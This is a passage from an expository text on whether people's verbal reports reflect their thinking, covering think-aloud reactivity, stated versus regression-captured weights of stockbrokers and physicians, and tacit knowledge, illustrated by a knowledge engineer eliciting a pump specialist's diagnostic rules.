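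### Whether people do what they say

If people can report the rule they are using, their behavior should match the rule they report. In a 1962 study, William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp seemed to show that it did not. People sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72 percent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or nearly equivalent rule only 48 percent of the time. When the experimenters rewarded correct rules, people stated one 93 percent of the time but sorted only 77 percent of the cards correctly.

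Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell reexamined these results in 1963. Someone who doesn't know the rule still has an even chance of choosing the right pile. If people knew the answer for 44 percent of the cards and guessed the rest, they would get half of the remaining 56 percent right, for a total of 72 percent. So they probably knew the answer about as often as they stated the rule. The other discrepancy arose because the rules were ambiguous for some of the pictures. New participants misplaced just as many cards even though Dulany and O'Connell had told them the rules. The researchers also checked what people had said on each trial, and found that people put the card somewhere other than where they said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

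Ericsson and Simon cite two other results of this kind. Schwartz asked people why they had placed each card where they did, and their reasons fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Frankel, Levine and Karpf gave people a series of problems, each with a sequence of 30 trials without feedback on their answers. Afterwards, people could describe a basis for their answers in more than 90 percent of these sequences.

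These figures are impressive, but some support the model better than others. In Dulany and O'Connell's data, people stated the rule first, and stating it may have made them follow it. Schwartz's result is the weakest, because people could have looked at where they had put the card and thought of a reason to match. In Johansson's experiments, people gave good reasons for choosing faces they had turned down. Frankel's result is better evidence of memory, because a description that fits 30 earlier answers is harder to make up. But all three studies used simple laboratory tasks in which a person could keep one short rule in mind and apply it repeatedly. A difficult diagnosis may depend on many things at once, some of which the expert simply recognizes.

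People can leave out part of even a short rule when they put it into words. In experiments published in 1974 and 1975, a psychologist named Wilson (not Nisbett's coauthor) asked people to write down the rule they had learned for a concept and then sort examples. A week later, they sorted the examples again using only what they had written, and strangers sorted them using the same descriptions. Agreement was high throughout, but people's second attempts matched the strangers' sorting better than their own first attempts. They had evidently known something they didn't write down. Ericsson and Simon suggest the instructions may have been too narrow, since people were asked for a rule and wrote about eight words on average. A knowledge engineer who asks for a rule may have the same problem.

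Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, studied 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs to predict the choices, using either earlier choices alone or both the choices and the transcripts. The researchers tested the programs on ten choices withheld from the language model. The programs based on both choices and transcripts predicted significantly better on average, and better for about 60 percent of the people.

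The transcripts therefore contained information that the earlier choices did not, which is roughly what privileged access requires. But someone who says "I hate losing money" reveals a preference that would help predict her next choice whether or not she was thinking about it during this one. Xie and colleagues also found that for 69 percent of people, adding the transcripts led to a different kind of program, such as one that evaluates each gamble separately before comparing the two. They take this as evidence that the transcripts reveal how people decide. To be sure of this, we would need to know how often the kind of program changes when the language model is rerun on the same choices, which they don't report.

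### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon argued that their model would predict most of the errors Nisbett and Wilson had collected. One reason was that people could answer many of the questions without consulting their memory of their thoughts. In one study, an experimenter told people "I noticed that you took more shock than average" and asked why they supposed they had. That question invites speculation. Outsiders could answer such questions just as well, which shows that answering them didn't require a memory of the event.

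Second, many of the questions required information that participants had never had in mind. As Smith and Miller also objected, people in one group cannot compare themselves with people in another. Those who had read about the messy crib could not remember how they would have reacted without reading about it. Other questions required people to summarize what they had done over many trials, although they had attended to only one trial at a time.

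Third, the questions often came too late. Retrieving the relevant thoughts from long-term memory would have taken effort, and unless the experimenter insisted, people were likely to give a plausible answer instead. Russo and colleagues later found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective reports on all four of their tasks, which supports this point but also suggests caution about retrospective reports in general.

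Experiments on paired words show that what people report can depend on how they are questioned. In several studies, people learned to pair one word with a second and the second with a third, which helped them later learn the first and third as a pair. When experimenters questioned them informally at the end, nobody seemed to have noticed using the second word as a link. In 1966, Dean and Martin instead showed people each word from the final list and asked exactly what had come to mind when they saw it. Most people reported using at least one linking word, and the advantage in learning seemed to come from the pairs for which they reported one. People who practiced the list ten more times reported fewer links, which would fit the model if the recall had become automatic.

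This resembles the experiment in which memorizing "ocean-moon" made people more likely to name Tide, and it suggests that better questions might have drawn out more about that connection, but nobody has shown this. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed provided little evidence about what people had been attending to, and that they could only speculate. Delay also does not explain every case. Maier questioned people as soon as they had solved the two-cord problem, and most still did not mention the hint.

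The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that their model places in short-term memory exactly the mental content and intermediate results that Nisbett and Wilson allowed people to know. They thought any remaining disagreement was about whether people are also aware of a mental process as it happens. Yet their own model gives people little access to the steps between one result and the next. Both sides could therefore agree on how much the man who remembered his mother's maiden name could report. But Ericsson and Simon thought a psychologist with enough intermediate results could work out his process, as the coder did with the multiplication.

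They still disagree about correct explanations. Nisbett and Wilson thought people probably draw these from causal theories, as they do incorrect ones. Ericsson and Simon thought a person who had the reason in mind can remember it if asked soon enough. The evidence supports Ericsson and Simon when the person is following a single rule that she can put into words. It is much less clear when she is attending to several things and only some of them affect her judgment. If the pump specialist says "hot housing, rattling, inlet" as she works, the engineer knows what she noticed and concluded, but not whether the heat affected her conclusion. He still has to work out the rule himself because, as van Someren and colleagues explain, people apply such rules without the rules entering working memory.

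## Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that the pump specialist will follow her usual steps if she only voices her thoughts, but may not if she has to explain them. Psychologists have tested both predictions many times.

### How researchers test for reactivity

To test whether thinking aloud changes the thinking, researchers usually give two randomly assigned groups the same problems and ask one to think aloud while the other works in silence. They then compare how many problems each group solved and how long it took. A difference in accuracy is more serious than a difference in time, because it suggests that talking changed how people solved the problems. People who merely take longer may still be going through the same steps.

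People who think aloud may score the same as people who work silently even if talking changed their thinking, since they may have switched to another method that works just as well. Russo and colleagues mention an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which thinking aloud didn't change which products people chose. But those who thought aloud seem to have compared the products more feature by feature and less brand by brand.

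Scores reveal even less about whether people describe their thinking accurately, since someone could solve every problem while giving a largely false account of the steps. To check the account, a researcher needs a second record of the same thinking, and eye movements sometimes provide one. Williams and Davids had soccer players watch simulated matches and judge where the final pass would go. According to *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, the players' verbal reports and eye movements showed about equally well which parts of the screen they attended to. The players left out some rapid shifts of attention but mentioned things they had noticed at the edge of their vision, which the eye tracker did not record. This comparison only checks what a person attended to, and researchers seldom have a second record of what the person concluded from it.

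### The average effect

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. It covered 94 studies, according to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019). *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) gives the results for two groups of these studies. In 47 studies, with 1,995 participants, people simply thought aloud. On average they did as well as people working in silence, but took longer. In another 27 studies, with 875 participants, people also had to explain their thinking, and on average this improved their performance. These results match the predictions of Ericsson's model, although he was one of the researchers testing it.

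Explaining one's actions can worsen performance. Dickson, McLennan and Omodei had people fight a simulated forest fire, and those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who said nothing. People who only thought aloud came in between, and their results were not reliably different from either group's. For an engineer, an improvement or a decline would equally be a warning that explaining had changed the thinking.

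Everyone in the studies of thinking aloud did one task at a time, unlike most experts at work. Emergency department physicians, for example, are interrupted about 16 times an hour. Hertzum and Holmegaard asked 32 people to play a code-breaking game, half of them while thinking aloud, and interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds in most rounds. A time limit of 25 seconds per guess did not alter the effect of thinking aloud, but interruptions did, and the effect depended on whether a sound, an on-screen signal or both announced them. Players who thought aloud also took longer to respond to interruptions.

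### Tasks on which talking changed the result

Russo and colleagues tested whether the model could predict which tasks were safe. They gave 24 students four tasks. Solving anagrams and choosing the better of two gambles should have been safe, because people already have the letters or numbers in mind as words. One choice, for example, was between a 32 percent chance of $6.90 and a 54 percent chance of $4.30. The other two tasks were riskier. Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of figures, requires them to find words for what they see. Adding three three-digit numbers mentally puts a heavy load on short-term memory, and Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could disrupt such tasks.

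| Task | Expected to be safe? | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Time when thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Yes | No reliable change | 44% longer |
| Gambles | Yes | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
| Raven's matrices | No | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Addition | No | 14 points lower | No reliable change |

The model's predictions were correct for anagrams and addition but wrong for gambles, and the risk it suggested for Raven's matrices did not materialize. Across all four tasks, thinking aloud had no reliable effect on accuracy, although it improved accuracy considerably on one task and reduced it considerably on another.

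Russo and colleagues suggest that the students who thought aloud did better at the gambling task because someone was listening. Choosing correctly required tedious multiplication, which a student working in silence might skip. They stress that this is speculation, and they also wonder which group behaved more like people outside the laboratory. If they are right about the motive, a specialist might check every gauge in front of an engineer but only two on an ordinary day.

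The experiment has weaknesses. Only six students did each task while thinking aloud. All the students had also practiced a method that required them to explain why they had looked where they did, which may have encouraged them to explain themselves later. One small experiment can't outweigh 47, but it can still support Russo and colleagues' advice to check each task against a silent control. They gave that advice because they concluded that theory could not yet identify the tasks on which talking is harmless.

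The effect can also depend on the speaker's age. In the first study of *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (2010), Fox and Charness tested 30 younger and 31 older adults. Thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, by an average of 11 IQ points according to Double and Birney, but did not raise the younger adults' scores. It made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but their test of this found no evidence for it. The result matters for knowledge elicitation, since a company may want to record a specialist because she is about to retire.

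### Insight problems

The most serious challenge to the model came from problems that people tend to solve suddenly, after getting stuck. In one, a prisoner escapes from a high tower by dividing a rope in half. Most people imagine him cutting it across, which doesn't help. The solution is to split it lengthwise. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, argued that people reach such solutions through memory processes they cannot report, and that talking draws attention to whatever they can easily put into words. Schooler had earlier found that describing a face made people worse at recognizing it, and called this verbal overshadowing.

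In one experiment, researchers interrupted students two minutes into each problem and had some write down how they had been trying to solve it while others did a crossword. The writing group solved 36 percent of the problems and the crossword group solved 46 percent, even though the writing group had an extra minute and a half to think about each one. In a second experiment, uninterrupted students did about as well as those who did the crossword, so the crossword did not explain the difference.

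Ericsson and Simon's model could explain those results, because writing down a strategy goes beyond thinking aloud. The third and fourth experiments were harder to explain, because students only had to say whatever crossed their minds. Talking again reduced their success on insight problems but not on logic problems of similar difficulty. In the fourth experiment, the success rates of silent and talking students differed by 35 percentage points on insight problems and by less than two on logic problems. Talking probably didn't do this by slowing students' thinking, because those who solved a problem while talking took no longer than those who solved it in silence.

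Ericsson and Simon replied in 1993 that the instructions were not quite standard. Students had been told to voice "anything you read, questions you ask yourself and so forth". Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, suggest that this may have prompted students to keep rereading the problem, which would strengthen their first, mistaken interpretation. Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non-verbal experience without reactivity*, made a similar point about the experiments on faces. People had to describe each feature in as much detail as possible for five minutes, which is very different from saying what comes to mind. The objection is convincing for the face experiments but only a possibility for the insight problems. If it is correct there, a few words in the instructions can greatly change the result.

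Later experiments suggest that thinking aloud interferes with spatial reasoning rather than with insight. Fleck and Weisberg trained people more thoroughly and found that thinking aloud had no effect on one well-known insight problem. In 2010, Gilhooly and colleagues gave 32 problems to 80 students, half of whom thought aloud. They had noticed that at least two of Schooler's three insight problems were largely spatial, whereas his logic problems were mostly verbal, so they included spatial and verbal problems of both types. Talking lowered the success rate on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but only 3 of the 16 verbal ones, and its effect was almost the same whether or not a problem required insight.

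The trouble may lie in putting shapes and positions into words, which under the model should slow people down without changing their steps. Slowing could be part of the explanation, since students had only four minutes for each problem. The procedure also lists a reminder to "explain what you are thinking and why", and if the experimenters used it on the students who were thinking aloud, the test did not isolate the effect of thinking aloud. But a specialist who judges a pump by the way it shakes, or a radiologist looking at a shadow, has to put something nonverbal into words, so neither can rely on results from verbal puzzles.

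A recent experiment with verbal puzzles had a result consistent with Gilhooly's. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, randomly assigned 99 people to think aloud or not while answering ten trick questions, such as what place a runner would be in after passing the person in second place. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how many people answered correctly or fell for the obvious wrong answer. But with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

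### Reporting during the task or afterwards

An engineer could avoid interfering with the work by letting the specialist finish before asking what she was thinking. Russo and colleagues also tested this method, questioning students immediately after each problem. Students who had only their answer in front of them reported much less than those who had thought aloud. For Raven's matrices, they averaged 4.6 statements per problem, compared with 17.7 for thinking aloud. For addition, students who could see the problem again made more statements than those who had thought aloud, 13.3 compared with 10.1. Russo and colleagues suspected that these students were working out the sum again and reporting that.

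The suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison treats the think-aloud reports as the standard, and those reports also leave things out. Some of the extra statements may have accurately described steps that people who talked while adding were too busy to mention. Delaying the report until after the task did not reliably prevent reactivity either. Students who knew they would have to report afterwards often showed changes in accuracy similar to those of students who talked as they worked.

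In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), Kuusela and Paul compared what people said during a decision task with what they said afterwards. People who spoke while deciding said more, and revealed more about the steps between seeing the options and choosing one. People who spoke afterwards said more about the final choice. Those later statements could be memories of why they chose as they did or justifications they thought of once they knew what they had chosen, and counting statements can't show which.

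### Recording an expert

The standard think-aloud instruction is also the safest one to give an expert. Gilhooly and colleagues told their students not to plan or explain what they said, and added, "Just act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself." The engineer still needs the practice problems because, as Ericsson and Simon point out, people expect to have to explain themselves, and one instruction may not overcome the habit.

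The setting also affects what experts say. A physician who voiced every possible diagnosis in front of a patient would frighten the patient and soon start holding some of them back. Adriaan de Groot avoided this problem in his chess studies by giving experts positions from unfamiliar games and having them think aloud with no opponent present. Later research found that people's ability to choose the best move in this situation closely matches their tournament results. The pump specialist could similarly work on real faulty pumps in a workshop, away from the customer.

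The engineer should not ask her, while she is working, why she did something, what her strategy is, or what each part of the pump sounds like. Schooler and Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's coauthor, showed that such questions can change a judgment. They had people taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings agreed quite well with those of professional tasters, but there was little agreement when people had first written down reasons for their preferences. If the engineer needs reasons, he should ask for them after all the recorded sessions are over, and he shouldn't tell her beforehand that he will.

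A researcher shouldn't rely on an expert to say whether thinking aloud affected her work. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 people how thinking aloud had influenced an online research task and identified 21 effects in their answers. Some people said it helped them concentrate, and others said it broke their concentration. They may all have been right, in which case an average would hide these differences. But nobody did the same task in silence for comparison, and Nisbett and Wilson found that people answered questions like this about what influenced them from causal theories.

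Thinking aloud is a sensible method to try because its average effect over many studies is zero, but this specialist may still diagnose pumps differently when she talks. The engineer could compare her accuracy on pumps she diagnoses aloud and pumps she diagnoses in silence, but he would need about 60 pumps in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 70 percent. A more practical check is whether the rules he has written from her protocols predict the diagnoses she made before he arrived.

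## Experts' stated weights compared with the weights in their judgments

The specialist's diagnoses can also show how much each piece of information affected her judgment. A think-aloud report seldom shows this, because when she says "hot housing," the engineer learns that she noticed the heat but not how much it changed her mind. Since the 1960s, psychologists have estimated such influences from large numbers of an expert's judgments and then asked the expert how much weight she thinks she gave each item. They can then check each person's report against their own judgments, whereas researchers in the job-applicant study could compare only group averages.

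### Estimating the weights

Psychologists call the method policy capturing. An expert judges many cases, all described by the same few cues, or pieces of information, and gives each case a number. The researcher then fits this equation to the results:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Here J is the judgment, the x's are the values of the cues, b₀ is a constant, and e is the part of the judgment the equation doesn't predict. Regression finds the b's that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each cue's b estimates how much the judgment changes when that cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. *Determinants of linear judgment* traces much of the interest in this use of regression to a series of papers from 1964. If researchers first put all the cues on a common scale, they can express each cue's b as a share of the total, and these shares are the captured weights.

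To estimate how much weight an expert gives each cue, researchers need cases in which the cues vary separately. If every hot pump also vibrates, they can't calculate whether the specialist relied on the heat or the vibration. Researchers therefore often make up the cases, so the expert judges descriptions instead of actual patients or pumps.

In an invented example, the pump specialist reads descriptions of 100 pumps, each giving the vibration, the temperature of the bearing housing and the age of the bearing. She rates from 0 to 100 how likely the bearing is to be worn. The b's are .63 for vibration, .18 for temperature and .09 for age. They add up to .90, so vibration has a captured weight of .63 ÷ .90, or 70 percent. The researcher then asks her to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much they influenced her, and asks a colleague who hasn't seen her ratings to guess.

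| Cue | Captured weight | Her stated weight | Colleague's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Heat | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Age of bearing | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Correlation with captured weights | | .63 | .98 |

The specialist fails Nisbett and Wilson's test because her colleague, as the observer, did better than her .63. That figure would pass for moderate self-insight in a study that tested only her. The colleague needed to know only what people usually look for in a worn bearing, so her answer gives no reason to think that she drew on anything he lacked.

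A correlation over three cues is also a crude measure. If she had moved five points from heat to vibration, her correlation would have risen from .63 to .89. A guess of 34, 33 and 33 would have scored .99, although it implies that the three cues mattered almost equally. Researchers who use this measure need more cues and many judges, and should look at how far apart the weights are.

### Stockbrokers, clinicians and what they were taught

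In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) tried a version of the method on two young stockbrokers. He asked Broker A for the smallest set of factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation, and he chose eleven, including dividend yield and the trends in quarterly earnings and trading volume. Slovic then made up descriptions of 128 companies, in which each factor was either high or low, or rising or falling. The brokers took the descriptions home and each spent about ten hours rating the companies from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy. Afterwards they divided 100 points among the eleven factors.

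On an index based on how far each factor moved the average rating, Broker A's stated weights were very close to the captured weights, and Broker B's were less close. Both brokers' stated weights were far off on a second index, based on each factor's share of the variation in the ratings. Slovic suggested that anyone who thinks experts should have some insight into their weights has a reason to prefer the first index. That may be a sensible way to choose an index, but a match on an index chosen for that reason can't also count as evidence of insight.

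Slovic used analysis of variance, a relative of regression, because it can detect when the effect of one factor depends on another. He found, for example, that A preferred companies with a high dividend when profit margins were falling, but a low one when margins were rising. When Slovic showed him a graph of this and asked why, A explained that a high dividend makes up for poor earnings, whereas a company with good prospects usually keeps its money for growth. A explained two other patterns equally well. But Slovic had just told him what to explain, so his answers don't show that he had these reasons in mind while rating. A might have explained a graph with the lines swapped just as well, as participants in Johansson's experiments did with swapped photographs.

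In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research on stated and captured weights, most of it on stockbrokers and on clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from their scores on a personality questionnaire. They concluded that self-insight was poor. Nisbett and Wilson quote their finding that every study that allowed the comparison showed "serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights". Nisbett and Wilson thought this was fair, but found it more striking that almost all the studies showed at least some match between the two sets of weights. Apart from some learning experiments, this match was nearly the only evidence they could find that people can report what influenced them.

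Nisbett and Wilson attributed the match between experts' stated weights and the weights in their judgments to training. A clinician learns that a high score on the questionnaire's schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, and so could say before seeing any cases that the score carries a lot of weight. Nisbett and Wilson remarked that nobody would want to call this "prospective introspection".

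Nisbett and Wilson therefore asked researchers to add what they called causal theory controls. Researchers could have experts state their weights before seeing the cases, state the weights that an average, ideal or particular colleague would use, or repeat the weights they were taught. An expert's stated weights would count as evidence of awareness only to the extent that adding them to these answers improved the prediction of the weights inferred from the expert's judgments. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the improvement would be small, and that a stockbroker's account of his neighbor's weights might predict the weights inferred from his own judgments just as well as his account of his own.

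Slovic's two brokers show that the choice of control matters. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone who picked stocks in roughly the same way, yet their ratings of the 128 companies had a correlation of only .32. A considered himself a technical analyst, relying mainly on charts of price and volume, while B leaned toward company accounts. The weights inferred from their ratings showed that both were right about themselves. If the researcher had used the average broker's weights as the control, A could have looked insightful merely because he was not average, even if he knew only that he was a technical analyst and what technical analysts look at. Asking him for a typical technical analyst's weights would have been a fairer test.

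### Physicians

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, had British family doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients and say how likely they would be to prescribe a drug. In the first study, 33 doctors considered drugs that lower blood fats, 34 considered drugs to prevent migraine, and 12 considered hormone replacement therapy. Each description contained a dozen or so cues, but on average only four had a detectable influence on a given doctor's judgments. The doctors' ratings of each cue's importance matched the weights inferred from their judgments by regression moderately well, but they overrated some cues. Some of this apparent overrating may occur because regression on a limited number of cases can miss a small influence.

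The doctors might have known their own policies without being able to turn them into ratings. Harries, Jonathan Evans and Ian Dennis tested this by showing 32 family doctors bar charts of policies and asking them to recognize their own. The results led Harries to reject the idea that the doctors had insight they could not state. A further analysis also ruled out the possibility that the mismatch came from fitting a linear equation to nonlinear judgments.

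In a more informative task, a computer hid each patient's details until the doctor asked for them. Thirty doctors made decisions about 100 patients, so Harries knew both which cues each doctor had looked at and which had affected the decisions. The cues the doctors had said were important resembled the ones they looked at more than the ones they used. For example, a doctor might always check a patient's weight and say that it matters, yet prescribe at the same rate to heavy and light patients.

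Ericsson and Simon's model would explain this well. The doctor can remember attending to the patient's weight, but she never attended to its effect on her decision. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that doctors look up what they were taught to look up, and call it important for the same reason. Harries found support for both explanations. The doctors had also rated the cues' importance earlier, in the first study's blood-fat task, so one who had called a cue important may have felt she ought to look at it. In any case, an engineer should be careful with a stated weight of 40 for heat, because the specialist may mean only that she always feels the housing.

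Physicians refer too few heart patients to rehabilitation programs, and refer women less often than men. In *Physicians' tacit and stated policies for determining patient benefit*, Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues (2013) asked 36 Canadian physicians to judge how likely 32 hypothetical patients were to benefit from rehabilitation. The patients differed in gender, age, type of heart procedure, motivation, and whether they had muscle or joint pain. On the whole, the physicians judged women less likely than men to benefit. They had modest insight into their own judgments, and the data suggested that one in three was unaware of being biased by gender.

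Some of these physicians may have been aware of the bias and unwilling to admit it. Either way, if a hospital had asked its physicians whether gender affected their referrals, many of those whose judgments it did affect would have denied it, and the hospital would have looked elsewhere for the cause of the disparity.

In both Harries's and Beckstead's research, physicians agreed with each other more in their stated weights than in their captured ones. A shared idea of how a physician ought to decide could explain this, but so could statistical error in the captured weights. With five characteristics and only 32 patients, that error could be large, and it would make physicians who decided in the same way appear to differ. The agreement is therefore some evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's account, but does not establish it without the controls they used.

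### Choices of homes and films

The most favorable results come from ordinary people choosing things for themselves. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three, people made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine attributes. Two of these studies used hypothetical rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After choosing, participants in all three studies reported how much each attribute had counted and how they had combined them. In the last two studies, observers tried to answer the same questions about someone else's choices.

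| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, choices varied | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and captured weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| People who named the best-fitting strategy | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80 or higher.

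Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone uses full weighting, which means giving each attribute a graded weight and adding up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide on a single attribute, treat every attribute she considers as equally important, or notice only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there were six possible strategies, including full weighting. Full weighting best described only 40 percent of the people.

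Suppose a woman always chooses the larger home. Size has all the weight in her choices, but if a researcher asks how much she cared about each attribute, she may give some points to the kitchen because she likes a good kitchen. She would then seem to have poor insight into her choices. Morris and colleagues also asked people whether they had used only one attribute, and which one, so that people like her could describe what they did. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, compared with only 15 percent of those choosing films.

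Allowing for shortcuts may not explain the whole improvement, because Morris and colleagues got similar results when they analyzed the weights in other ways. Unlike physicians seeing patients, the participants were also told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report on it.

Each observer saw all the choices that one person had made and earned a bonus for describing them accurately. This made Nisbett and Wilson's test harder for the choosers to pass, because these observers had more to go on than a general description. The choosers still did better, without a bonus. Their average correlation was higher by .17 for homes and .25 for films, which puts the observers at about .63 and .32. The choosers were also more likely to name the right strategy, though by a smaller margin. Researchers have since adapted the design to language models.

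The choosers had information that the observers lacked, but it did not necessarily come from observing their own thinking. A man who knows that he hates traffic noise could have said so before seeing any of the homes. Morris and colleagues found that observers who resembled the chooser in age and other demographics were no more accurate, and that people with more experience of such choices did not report them better. This counts against explanations based on beliefs that similar people share, but people of the same age and background can have very different tastes. Asking people for their weights beforehand, as Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, would have been a more direct check. An engineer can leave the question open, because either way the chooser could tell him something he would not have learned from watching 100 choices.

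Experts might not do as well, for several reasons. Someone choosing a home is consulting her own preferences, so there is no fact about the home for her to get wrong. A pump specialist is estimating wear in a bearing, and she may report the signs that ought to indicate it because those are what she would teach an apprentice. The homes' attributes were also named in a table, whereas a specialist has to pick out a rattle for herself. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that are presented less explicitly. After years of practice, a specialist may also recognize a fault without any intermediate steps that she could report.

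The physicians' results point the same way, but they are hard to compare with the choosers' results because the two groups differed in training, task and the statistical methods researchers applied to them. A study that gave physicians the full set of possible strategies, and paid other physicians to predict the first group's weights, would show whether expertise itself makes the difference.

### Whether captured weights describe a process

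All these studies are open to the objection that they compare an expert's words with a regression equation, when nobody thinks by solving one. Researchers in the field accept this. Harries calls such models paramorphic, meaning that they have the same general shape as the judge's policy, although the judge may represent it quite differently in her mind.

Comparing stated weights with weights estimated from judgments can make an accurate report look wrong. Harries found that doctors prescribed drugs to lower blood fats only to patients they considered at high risk of heart disease, but that some of them refused the drugs to high-risk patients who smoked. Smoking could therefore count both for the drug, by raising the risk, and against it. If the two effects roughly canceled out, the weight for smoking estimated from a doctor's decisions would be close to zero. A doctor who correctly said that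 smoking mattered a great deal would then be scored as mistaken.

Allowing for more strategies reduces this problem without removing it. Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers whose strategies they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for over 80 to 90 percent of them. So the method works for someone who uses one of the six strategies and sticks to it, but a person who started with the kitchen and switched to size halfway through would not fit any of them. Morris and colleagues think such errors mostly make people look less accurate than they are, which is plausible if the errors are random. But people could also look more accurate than they are, if they report a loose habit as a neat rule and the model fits the same rule to their choices.

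The objection is strongest against using captured weights to describe how an expert thinks, and much weaker against using them to show that something influenced her. If a physician's ratings reliably fall when the only change in a description is from a man to a woman, then gender affected the ratings, and a physician who says it didn't is wrong. This conclusion holds whether or not the physician arrived at the ratings by multiplying and adding, as long as gender was varied separately from everything else.

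An engineer could use the pump specialist's captured weights in the same limited way. If changing the temperature in the descriptions hardly changes her ratings, he has good reason to question a rule that makes heat as important as vibration. But the equation covers only the cues he thought to include. The descriptions did not include rattling, so the equation has no weight for the sound that settled her diagnosis of the thirteenth pump.

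## Tacit knowledge and the skills experts cannot describe

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot put into words. The pump specialist could name the rattle as soon as the engineer asked about the thirteenth pump. She might find it much harder to say how that rattle differs from that of a loose guard, even if she never confuses the two.

Someone who calls an expert's skill tacit may mean any of three things. The expert may once have followed a rule consciously and no longer attend to it, in which case better questions might help her recall it. She may have learned a regularity from experience that nobody ever put into words, in which case a knowledge engineer would have to infer it from her decisions. Or she may follow no rule at all, in which case asking her for one is a waste of time. Writers on expertise often fail to distinguish these claims, although evidence for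 one is seldom evidence for the others.

### Polanyi's idea

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that a cyclist can keep his balance without knowing how he does it, or while being entirely wrong about how. Similarly, we can recognize a friend's face at a glance, though almost any description of him would fit millions of other people. British police at the time supplemented witnesses' descriptions with a file of 550 facial features on slides, from which a witness could assemble a likeness.

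Polanyi thought people can't fully describe their skills because of where they direct their attention. A cyclist attends to riding and relies on many small movements without noticing them, so he can't say what they are. If he did attend to them, he would ride worse, just as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked in a similar way. Students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn to recognize the disease at the bedside.

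Polanyi thought that some tacit knowledge could be made explicit. He accepted that studies of people's movements could identify some of the acts that make up a skill. He also described experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when asked. They had learned a regularity without putting it into words, and could easily notice the right syllables once someone had identified them. But Polanyi also held that nobody can acquire a skill just by learning its parts, because learners have to discover for themselves how to coordinate them. This is closer to the claim that no set of rules would be enough. Later writers developed different parts of his idea.

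### Rules that practice has compiled

Like Ericsson and Simon, Feigenbaum compared knowledge that no longer needs conscious attention, such as how to tie one's shoes, to a compiled computer program. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a detailed account of how practice compiles knowledge. In his theory, described in *Skill Acquisition* (1985), thinking consists of applying if-then rules to the contents of working memory. A beginner has some facts about the subject and a few rules that work for any subject, such as copying the solution to a similar problem. When a sequence of these rules leads to a solution, the mind combines them into a single rule that produces the same result directly.

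Anderson's main example is a student, BR, who was learning the programming language LISP. She had to define a function that returned the first item of a list. She had a general template and an example that converted Fahrenheit to centigrade, and she copied them piece by piece. The example had parentheses where the name of her list belonged, so she wrongly put the name in parentheses too and needed several attempts to correct the mistake.

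A computer simulation went through the same major steps and then formed two new rules. One was for writing the outline of a function without consulting the example, and the other was for writing the variable's name without parentheses. Both BR and the simulation solved the next problem much faster. Among students using Anderson's tutoring program, the median time to type the outline fell from 237 seconds on the first problem to 96 on the second, and the median number of errors in it fell from two to zero.

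The improvement fits the theory, but the students might simply have remembered what they had typed a few minutes earlier. Nobody had told BR when to leave out the parentheses, and she found out by trial and error, so the simulation's rule may be one she never put into words rather than one she forgot. Anderson thought his account applied even to skills that people seem to pick up entirely from examples.

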